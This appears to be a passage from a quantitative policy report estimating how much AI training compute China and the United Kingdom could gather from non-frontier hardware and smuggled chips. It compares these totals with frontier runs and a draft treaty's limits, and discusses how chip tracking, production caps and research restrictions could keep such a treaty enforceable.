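| Step | CPU-only servers | Personal computers | Older accelerators and supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware the state could legally take and find | 90% (80–100) | 20% (5–50) | 90% (80–100) |
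| Not needed by others | 25% (10–50) | 50% (30–80) | 50% (30–80) |
| Enough memory and a usable connection | 70% (50–90) | 30% (10–50) | 80% (60–95) |
| **Available share** | **16% (6–33)** | **3% (0.5–9)** | **36% (20–60)** |
| Speed kept after linking | 30% (10–60) | 10% (1–50) | 60% (40–80) |

The British calculation changes only the factors for ownership and law. It assumes that 70% of server capacity would work without the owners' consent, and that the government could find and legally take 80% of that. This second factor is also 80% for older accelerators, but 10% for PCs. The resulting available shares are 10% for servers, 1.5% for PCs and 32% for older accelerators.

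The results are in thousands of H100e at 16-bit peak speed. The ranges treat errors as independent and include the uncertainty in the national totals. The figures after linking still need to be multiplied by the utilisation of a single device.

| Class | China: stock | China: available | China: after linking | UK: stock | UK: available | UK: after linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU-only servers | 1,200 | 190 (40–540) | 57 (9–200) | 150 | 15 (3–43) | 4.4 (0.6–16) |
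| Personal computers | 2,800 | 84 (10–310) | 8 (0.4–66) | 500 | 7.5 (1–31) | 0.8 (0–6) |
| Older accelerators and supercomputers | 100 | 36 (12–85) | 22 (7–54) | 10 | 3.2 (1–9) | 1.9 (0.4–5) |
| Phones, consoles and embedded chips | 2,300 | 0 | 0 | 410 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6,400** | **310 (140–730)** | **87 (36–240)** | **1,100** | **25 (12–62)** | **7 (3–20)** |

The errors are probably correlated, because a government that is good at organizing servers may also be good at organizing PCs. Adding up the low ends and the high ends separately gives a wider range for China's available hardware, about 60,000 to 940,000 H100e.

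The 84,000 H100e from Chinese PCs would be about 1.4 million fairly fast graphics cards, which is within the range IAPS considered possible to buy. Running them at 300 watts each would take 420 megawatts, so a government that wanted them in one place would also need large buildings with spare power.

A treaty like MIRI's draft would monitor supercomputers and large clusters of older accelerators. Excluding those machines, and after losses from linking the remaining hardware together, China would have about 65,000 H100 equivalents and the United Kingdom about 5,000.

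### Whether scattered hardware is useful to a state

One view is that ordinary hardware is practically useless for a large training run because it is scattered, slow to communicate and hard to organize. According to Domino Theory, the Beijing think tank Dong Fang Hong made a similar argument about mobilization in general, that resources are only potential until officials can quickly identify, organize and legally allocate them. Folding@home also supports this view, since it handled scattered machines only by giving them independent tasks.

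The opposing view is that a government could reach a large part of the stock through the few companies that control so many of the servers. Cloud companies hold about half of the world's servers, and their engineers can already start a program on thousands of machines at once. Hoffman argues that China's law treats technology companies as part of the mobilization system in peacetime, and that the draft calls for data services to help officials see which resources are available. For AI chips, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that combining American AI compute under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have.

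Each view fits a different kind of hardware. PCs, phones and consoles hold more than three-quarters of China's non-frontier compute but supply only about a tenth of what remains after losses from linking machines together, while servers supply about two-thirds. Even a state that controlled the servers might not be able to use them fully, because they might be busy or spend most of their time waiting for each other. The next table shows how much China's total after linking losses changes when one estimate varies and the others stay at their central values.

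| Estimate | Low to high | China's total after linking (thousand H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU-only servers in China | 0.4–2.5 million H100e | 49–148 |
| Server capacity not needed by others | 10–50% | 53–143 |
| Speed that servers keep after linking | 10–60% | 49–143 |
| Speed that PCs keep after linking | 1–50% | 79–120 |
| PC capacity the state could take and find | 5–50% | 80–99 |

The size of the server stock matters as much as the steps because nobody knows how many of the CPUs have matrix units. Engineers could test the linking losses on a few thousand ordinary servers, but how much server capacity others could do without depends on how much disruption a government would accept. PCs would matter as much as servers only if the state could find about half of them and gather their cards into large buildings. They would then add about 105,000 H100e after linking losses, compared with 57,000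 from servers.

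## Comparison with frontier training runs

China could probably complete about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training in 90 days with the non-frontier hardware it could take over. That is a little under half the computation of the largest known training run, but 230 times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The United Kingdom could complete about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 4% of the largest known run and 19 times the limit.

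### The stock of AI chips

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million H100e were operating at that date if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

The stock has grown quickly since then. If it grows 2.6-fold in 2026, the yearly rate Li found for 8-bit capacity, cumulative sales will reach about 52 million H100e by the end of the year. A second calculation gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were new that year. The capacity sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, so 2026 would add 33 million and bring the total to 53 million. Both results come from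 the same sales data, so their agreement is weak confirmation. With the same installation delays as before, 32 to 41 million H100e would be operating at the end of 2026.

The newspaper article *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 large sites had about 12 million H100 equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million in July, which is probably too high because the list includes sites under construction.

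A year ago, the world's non-frontier hardware, at 31 million H100e, was therefore larger than the stock of AI chips. It is now about 60% as large. Both numbers could change with better data. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in March 2026 a disclosure from Amazon cut the estimated number of its Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Each chip equals about 0.66 H100e, so the correction removed 0.7 million H100e, more than twice what China could take from its non-frontier hardware.

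Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the stock five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
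| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert that capacity into a number of chips, assuming OpenAI's mix of chips matches what Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100e. The figures for Google and Meta are less certain because both companies also use their chips for advertising and other products, and Google rents out many of its chips.

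OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it has grown at that rate for another year, it now has about 7 million H100e. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a reported $6.8 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025.

### The size of the largest runs

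Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its predecessor, Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

The word "known" matters because leading developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train their models, and Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI has compared their models' test scores with those of models whose training computation is known. This can identify models that probably passed a given threshold of computation, but it is a poor way to measure the size of a record-breaking run.

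Two rough calculations suggest how large an undisclosed run could be. The first uses the growth of computation in frontier runs, which has been about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would now be about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The second starts from the largest data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI projected in June would reach 1.1 million H100e in July. That fits a November report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which puts Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives Horinger 81,000 H100e, so Colossus 2 would have about 1.2 million.

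If all of Colossus 2 worked on one model for 90 days at 40% of its 16-bit peak, it would complete 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than four months. Runs that large are possible, especially if a developer links several sites, but nobody outside the companies knows whether one has happened.

GPT-4, an older model, offers a smaller training run for comparison. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. At 35% utilisation, that run would have used about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

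### Converting hardware into training computation

One H100e running at its 16-bit peak for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, would perform 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The calculation works in both directions:

- **From hardware to computation.** 100,000 H100e at 30% utilisation for 90 days complete 100,000 × 0.30 × 7.7 × 10²¹ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- **From computation to hardware.** Completing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 5% utilisation takes 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.05 × 7.7 × 10²¹) ≈ 1.3 million H100e.

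A rate of 30% is reasonable for AI chips once interruptions are included. Scattered hardware achieves a much lower rate, and the next table shows how much this raises the peak capacity needed to finish a run in 90 days.

| Run | FLOP | At 30% | At 10% | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty limit | 10²⁴ | 430 | 1,300 | 2,600 | 13,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 9,500 | 29,000 | 57,000 | 290,000 |
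| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 220,000 | 650,000 | 1.3 million | 6.5 million |
| Possible run in late 2026 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 million | 6.5 million | 13 million | 65 million |

### What China and the United Kingdom could train

China would have 87,000 H100e after linking losses, but a single device sustains only part of its peak speed, about 32% in the server fleet, 40% for older accelerators and 37% for gaming cards. The sustained speed would therefore equal that of about 30,000 H100s running at full peak. Overall utilisation would be about 10%, because the state would have had to take 310,000 H100e.

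| | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Available hardware (H100e) | 310,000 | 25,000 |
| After linking losses (H100e) | 87,000 | 7,000 |
| Sustained speed (H100s at full peak) | 30,000 | 2,500 |
| Computation in 90 days (FLOP) | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Range | 0.9–6.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.8–5.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Time to match Grok 4 | 6.5 months | 6.5 years |
| Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | 9 hours | 5 days |

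Without the supercomputers and older accelerators that the draft treaty would monitor, the 90-day totals fall to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for China and 1.3 × 10²⁵ for the United Kingdom.

Estimates of the largest training run China could do range from less than a fifth the size of Grok 4's to larger than Grok 4's, so it is unclear whether China could match a frontier run from 2025. It almost certainly could not match the largest runs now possible. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take China more than five years by the central estimate and nearly two years at the top of the range.

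The comparison with the treaty limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is much more certain. China's hardware would pass that limit in 90 days even if the central estimate were 200 times too high, and the low end of the British range is eight times the limit. A high enough limit would change the result. China would need about four days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but 13 months to reach 10²⁷, the highest limit among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. The United Kingdom would need 13 years to reach 10²⁷.

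A training run of 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on scattered servers would probably produce a weaker model than the same computation on closely linked AI chips, because a model learns less from each token when machines communicate less often. But a run does not have to be large by current standards to be useful. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a computation that China's available hardware could complete in about 31 hours.

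### Undeclared AI chips

A government that wanted to break a treaty might not use ordinary hardware if it had AI chips that inspectors did not know about. The best evidence on how many chips can escape official records comes from smuggling past US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the upper end of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

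The estimate combines two methods:

- **Diversion.** Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips, half of them in a single case involving the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI adjusts for false or exaggerated allegations and for smuggling that nobody detected. This gives a median of 530,000 H100e.
- **Resale.** Reporters have counted sellers in China's grey market and described how much they sell. Multiplying the two, and adding an allowance for buyers who bypass the market, gives a median of 700,000 H100e.

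Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, the share of diverted chips that investigators and journalists have found. Epoch AI's median estimate is 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. It based the median partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

Trade records are another kind of evidence. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, some of which may already be counted in the other cases. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, says its count of diverted chips is almost certainly too low because it covers only six months of government records and includes only chips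 that the documents explicitly mention.

China could still declare smuggled chips when it joined a treaty, and many belong to companies that already use them for other work. But manufacturers' sales records would not list these chips as Chinese, so inspectors who started with those records would have more trouble catching a false declaration.

At 30% utilisation, 660,000 H100e could complete 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, three times Grok 4's computation. The state would need only 100,000 of those chips, or 15%, to match what China could get from all its available non-frontier hardware. It could also leave legally acquired or Chinese-made chips out of its declaration. China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That would have been about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, so 100,000 would be 5% of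 that. A gap of this size would be too small to detect from sales estimates alone, since Epoch AI's estimates are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes a similar assumption about scale. In one branch, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, or 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million, and progresses slowly because its share is so small. It could still complete about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilisation. Adding all of China's available non-frontier hardware would raise that by about a fifth, or by 8% to 57% across the range. Ordinary hardware would therefore supplement hidden AI chips if a state had several hundred thousand of them, and would matter most to a state that had very few.

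### Computation beyond the final run

Comparing a state's capacity with one training run makes the state look closer to the frontier than it is. A published compute figure, such as Grok 4's, covers only the finished model's training. Researchers first train many smaller models to test changes in design, data and training methods, and some large runs fail. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not final training runs.

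The computation used in a model's final training run can be a misleading guide to the total used to develop it. OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total development probably took more, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

OpenAI's computing capacity averaged about 0.9 million H100e during 2025 if its growth was steady, and the company split it roughly evenly between research and serving users. At 30% utilisation, the research half would have performed about 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP over the year, or eight times the total for Grok 4's final training run. China's available hardware could perform 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year after losses from linking it together, about a fifth of OpenAI's research total. If OpenAI's capacity has quadrupled again in 2026 and the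 split is unchanged, that share falls to about 5%.

Scattered hardware is better suited to experiments than to one large run, because separate experiments do not need to exchange data. If every experiment fitted on one machine, China would avoid the losses from linking machines and could perform about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. That is an upper limit, because results from small models do not always hold for large ones, and larger experiments would need many machines.

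A state could also manage with less research than a leading developer, because it could copy published methods and start from a model whose weights are already public. Commercial developers cannot easily use all their chips for one run. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and that tying up about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible" when the company needed them for users and experiments. A government project would have no customers to serve and could use all its computing power for a single model, though it would then have none left to test whether its methods worked.

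## Growth of unmonitored hardware while training is capped

The total speed of the world's non-frontier hardware grows about 15% a year, or about 13% during the present memory shortage. If a treaty capped the size of training runs, this growth alone would double the computing power of that hardware in about five years. Better training methods matter much more, since cutting the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year has the same effect as doubling the hardware every eight months.

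### A model with two growth factors

Suppose that uncovered compute grows by a factor g each year, and that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor a. A state whose unmonitored hardware can perform C FLOP today has, after t years, a reach of:

**reach = C × (g × a)ᵗ**

Reach is measured in FLOP at today's training efficiency. For example, suppose a stock of hardware can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and each year the stock grows by a factor of 1.2 (g) and training efficiency by a factor of 3 (a). A year later, the hardware could perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Its reach would be 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because it could train as capable a model as that much computation does now.

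Scher and colleagues take their value of 3 for *a* from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. That estimate is an average over years when developers had more computing power each year to test ideas, so *a* might be lower under a cap on training. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but this is not an estimate of *a*, because it includes the effect of cheaper chips and measures the cost of using models, not of training them.

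| g | a | Yearly growth in reach | After 5 years | After 10 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.2× | 2.5× | 6.2× | 3.8 years |
| 1.4 | 1 | 1.4× | 5.4× | 29× | 2.1 years |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8× | 19× | 360× | 14 months |
| 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.1× | 41× | 1,700× | 11 months |
| 1.2 | 3 | 3.6× | 600× | 370,000× | 6.5 months |
| 1.4 | 3 | 4.2× | 1,300× | 1.7 million× | 5.8 months |

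One year of threefold progress in training methods extends the reach of unmonitored hardware about as much as six years of 20% annual hardware growth. Over five years, raising the annual hardware growth factor g from 1.2 to 1.4 roughly doubles that reach, while raising the annual methods factor a from 1 to 3 multiplies it by 243.

The UK hardware that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored could complete about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If that hardware grew by a factor of 1.2 a year (g = 1.2) and methods did not improve, the UK would need 20 years to match Grok 4's training. If methods also became three times as efficient each year (a = 3), it would need just under three years. China, starting from 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would match a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 19 years without progress in methods, or in 2.7 years with it. These times assume that the available share of hardware and the losses from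 linking machines stay the same.

Better methods also help legal training. After five years at a = 3, a run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP using today's methods, or about half of Grok 4's training compute. A treaty meant to keep AI below a certain level of ability could therefore fail without anyone cheating. If secret and legal projects use the same methods, hardware growth determines how far ahead a secret project can get.

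### Growth in each class

The table gives estimates of g for each class at 16 bits. They are judgements based on unit sales and speed per unit.

| Class | Stock (million H100e) | g on trend | g during the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 14 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| Phones and tablets | 7.8 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| CPU-only servers | 4.9 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Game consoles | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Embedded chips | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
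| Older accelerators | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Supercomputers | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| **All** | **31** | **1.15** | **1.13** |

Unit sales of PCs and phones were roughly flat before this year, so nearly all the growth in their total computing power came from faster models. The computing power of servers is growing faster because matrix units are still spreading. If 40% of the CPUs in this year's 16 million ordinary servers have matrix units, those servers add about 1.4 million H100e, while retiring the old machines they replace removes only 0.2 million. Growth should slow once most servers have matrix units.

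Console capacity grows in jumps. At 32-bit precision, a PlayStation 5 is about 5.6 times as fast as the original PlayStation 4, so the next generation could raise g well above 1.1 for a few years. The stock of older accelerators can only shrink, because the class has a fixed end date. With an average life of six years, it loses about a third of its capacity in the next year.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* suggests slower growth. It forecasts that consumer computing power will reach twice its current level in the mid-2030s, which implies a g of about 1.08. At a g of 1.15, it would double by around the end of 2031. According to the essay, chip prices per FLOP fall 30% a year, so constant spending would buy 1.43 times as much speed each year. Consumer hardware has improved more slowly than that, partly because people also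 pay for screens, cameras and memory, so a g of 1.4 is a high case.

The computing capacity of NPUs is growing much faster than that of other PC hardware. The number of PCs in use with an NPU roughly doubled this year, to about 260 million. If 70% of the PCs sold in 2027 have an NPU rated at 45 trillion 8-bit operations a second, total NPU capacity would double again, and the 8-bit capacity of all PCs would grow by about 25% in a year. Very little of the added capacity would help with training unless software for NPUs improves.

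Some new PCs could matter more because their graphics processors can use the computer's main memory. AMD's Ryzen AI Max chips support 128 gigabytes of this shared memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion on an RTX 5090. These machines are slower than a good gaming card, so they make room for larger models without adding much speed. Eleven of them in one office would also exceed the 1,280 gigabytes in the draft treaty's memory test, if inspectors counted shared memory as accelerator memory.

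AI chips are adding computing power much faster than non-frontier hardware is. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that manufacturers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e. All non-frontier hardware together gains about 4 to 5 million H100e in a year.

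Without a treaty, non-frontier hardware would soon be a small part of the world total. If a treaty stopped the production of AI chips, its share would grow instead, because the monitored stock would shrink as chips wore out while people went on buying phones and PCs.

### The memory shortage

In 2026, AI demand for memory chips has held back the growth of consumer hardware. Long-term supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available capacity, according to IDC's December forecast, reported in 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026).

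| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.09 billion (−14.0%) | 953 million (−12.6%) |
| PCs shipped | 255 million (−13.9%) | 227 million (−11.2%) |

The PC figures come from Faisal's *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (2026). The percentages imply that IDC now counts about 296 million PCs for 2025, up from the 285 million it first reported. Phone shipments fell by a record 22% in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

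These forecasts are still changing. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast a larger fall in phone shipments this year than IDC now expects. IDC expects memory supply to ease in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, and phone shipments to rise by only 3.1% that year.

A drop in sales reduces total capacity by a smaller percentage, because one year's sales are only part of the installed base. If PCs last six years and each year's models are 15% faster than the last, the sales IDC forecasts would lower the growth of PC capacity from 15% a year to 11% in 2026 and 9% in 2027. Owners who keep old machines longer would offset some of that slowdown.

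The drop in phone shipments is also mostly in slow phones. IDC expects shipments of low-priced phones to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. At 0.2 trillion FLOP/s each, the missing 353 million phones would have added 70,000 H100e, about 3% of what a normal year's phone sales add. By subtraction, shipments of all other phones rise about 5% over the same two years, from 734 to 773 million, although some of those may be low-end phones whose prices have risen. IDC expects Apple's shipments to fall 2.8% in 2027 and Android shipments to fall 15.8%.

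PCs show a similar shift. TechSpot's *PC shipments are falling, but manufacturers are making more money* (2026) reports that makers are earning more from expensive AI PCs while selling fewer machines.

A treaty that halted the production of AI chips could end the memory shortage, because manufacturers would have much more memory to sell to makers of phones and PCs. The stock of those devices could then grow faster just as inspectors began to rely on it growing slowly. Sales might take time to recover, though. Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports that analysts do not expect PC sales to rebound even if demand for AI cools.

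### Chips designed to fit a legal limit

Defining which hardware is monitored also changes what companies make. US export controls on China are the best precedent. The rules of October 2022 restricted chips that had both high processing speed and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the processing speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. A year later, the government dropped the test for link speed and tightened the limits on processing speed. Nvidia replaced both chips with the H20, which has a much lower processing speed than the H100 but moves data from memory faster.

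Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates show the change:

| Chip | Period | Chips sold | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Late 2022 to end of 2023 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 2023 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2024 | 963,000 | 0.15 | 144,000 |

Nvidia sold about 28,000 A800s in the quarter the first rules took effect. The second set of rules cut the speed of the best permitted chip by 85%, but Nvidia sold so many H20s that the total for 2024 was only 7% below that of the A800 and H800 combined.

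Low prices can weaken a per-chip limit in the same way. The B30A, which Nvidia hoped to sell in China, reportedly had half the performance of its flagship B300 at half the price. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) concluded that the B30A would give buyers roughly the same capabilities as the B300, because they could buy two B30As for the price of one B300.

A fixed numerical limit also covers more consumer chips every year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, for example, counts any chip with a total processing performance of at least 4,000 and a performance density (that score divided by the chip's area) of at least 4, which is just below an A100. An RTX 5090 already qualifies, with a score of about 6,700, while an RTX 5080 falls just short at 3,600. If each tier of gaming card gets 20% faster a year, the RTX 5070's successors will pass 4,000 in about four years. Governments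 would then have to monitor ordinary gaming cards or raise the limit, and raising it would let manufacturers sell faster unmonitored chips.

Factories that lost their AI orders could make the second problem worse. American AI chip designers used 10–12% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025. If those wafers were used for mid-range gaming GPUs instead, they would add about 5 million H100e a year, enough to raise g from 1.15 to about 1.3. People would have to buy more than twice as many gaming GPUs as they do now, so prices would have to fall a long way.

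### How long chip tracking can work

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* scenario relies on the United States and China knowing where nearly all AI chips are. Alexander, who wrote a small part of it, explains the time limits in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), though he presents the essay as his own opinion and not the project's. He gives three reasons not to wait too long:

- Arms-control agreements tend to break down, so governments should finish what they want to do within a decade or two.
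- Each side might hide about 1.5% of its chips. The project calculates that a secret programme using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving. Once a university-sized cluster can train a dangerous model, neither side can be sure that the other has no hidden project. Alexander expects this to become pressing "before a few decades are up".

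Only the last of these concerns ordinary hardware, and its timescale depends heavily on a. A cluster of 100 H100s could complete about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilisation. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which may be near today's frontier, is about 22,000 times larger. The table shows how long it would take for such a cluster to match it.

| a | Cluster stays the same | Cluster gets 1.4 times faster each year |
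|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 years | 7 years |
| 1.5 | 25 years | 13 years |
| 1.2 | 55 years | 19 years |

Tracking could therefore plausibly be enough for "a few decades" only if progress in training methods slows a great deal. At the historical rate of progress, it would stop being enough within a decade, or sooner if a model less capable than today's best could be dangerous.

### Remedies and their costs

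Scher and colleagues would let governments change the draft's thresholds after the treaty takes effect. To offset threefold progress each year, they would have to divide the minimum size of a monitored cluster by three annually. The minimum would fall from 16 H100e to 5.3, 1.8, 0.6 and then 0.2 after four years, when a single RTX 5090 would count as a cluster. A year later, the rule would cover at least 40 million graphics cards that are in use today. Lowering the threshold can therefore work for only a few years before inspectors would have to monitor private homes, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong.

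*Plan A* would regulate the supply of consumer hardware instead. According to Astral Codex Ten, *Plan A* estimates that a frontier training run would need 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, too many for a government to enlist secretly. If consumer hardware were on track to double, governments could limit it without requiring a licence to own a laptop. They could cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, which would work like a tax, or they could require chips that cannot train AI.

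The 5–10% estimate looks low for scattered hardware. It equals 1.6 to 3.1 million H100e, which would have to sustain 21–42% of peak speed to complete 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. Alexander notes that the largest successful decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, using AI chips. But a trigger based on the amount of hardware would not account for progress in methods. If a = 3, the share of devices needed for the same ability would fall from 5–10% to about 2–3% in one year, even with no new devices.

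Redesigned chips would also be hard to make secure. In 2021, Nvidia sold gaming cards that slowed down when they detected Ethereum mining, and miners had fully bypassed the restriction by May 2022. Blocking training would be even harder, because games and finished AI models use the same matrix multiplications as training does.

Controlling chip factories is easier because there are few of them. *Plan A* would require factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections. Alexander guesses that this would raise AI chip prices by a few per cent, and he compares the scheme to the rules for medicines such as Xanax. He adds that in January the US government began requiring an outside laboratory to check that certain chips are no faster than their makers report. Such tests could reveal a chip that exceeds a treaty's limit, but not whether the limit is set at the right level.

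Extending production limits to consumer chips would be far more disruptive, since the same factories supply phones, cars and hospitals. It would also do little by itself. With *a* = 3, reach would still grow 2.55-fold a year even if production stopped and the stock shrank by 15% a year.

MIRI's draft would restrict research. Scher and colleagues worry about steady progress and about breakthroughs that could come with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at once. A different approach to AI might also need far less computing power than current ones. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and inspectors would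 check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

Restricting research has serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that it is normally a bad idea and that a government could abuse its power to track researchers. They propose narrow rules with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars, and argue that a private company with superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. Compliance would also be harder to verify than chip production, because a new method can spread as text or code.

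*Plan A* would instead require companies to publish the research behind their models, so that no company or country could keep a large lead. Any secret project could then use the newest methods too, whereas MIRI's approach would keep those methods from it if the restrictions held. If hardware grows by a factor of 1.2 a year (g), halving the yearly gain from better methods (a) from 3 to 1.5 would reduce the five-year growth in reach from about 600-fold to 19-fold. Stopping hardware growth entirely while a stayed at 3 would reduce it only to 243-fold.
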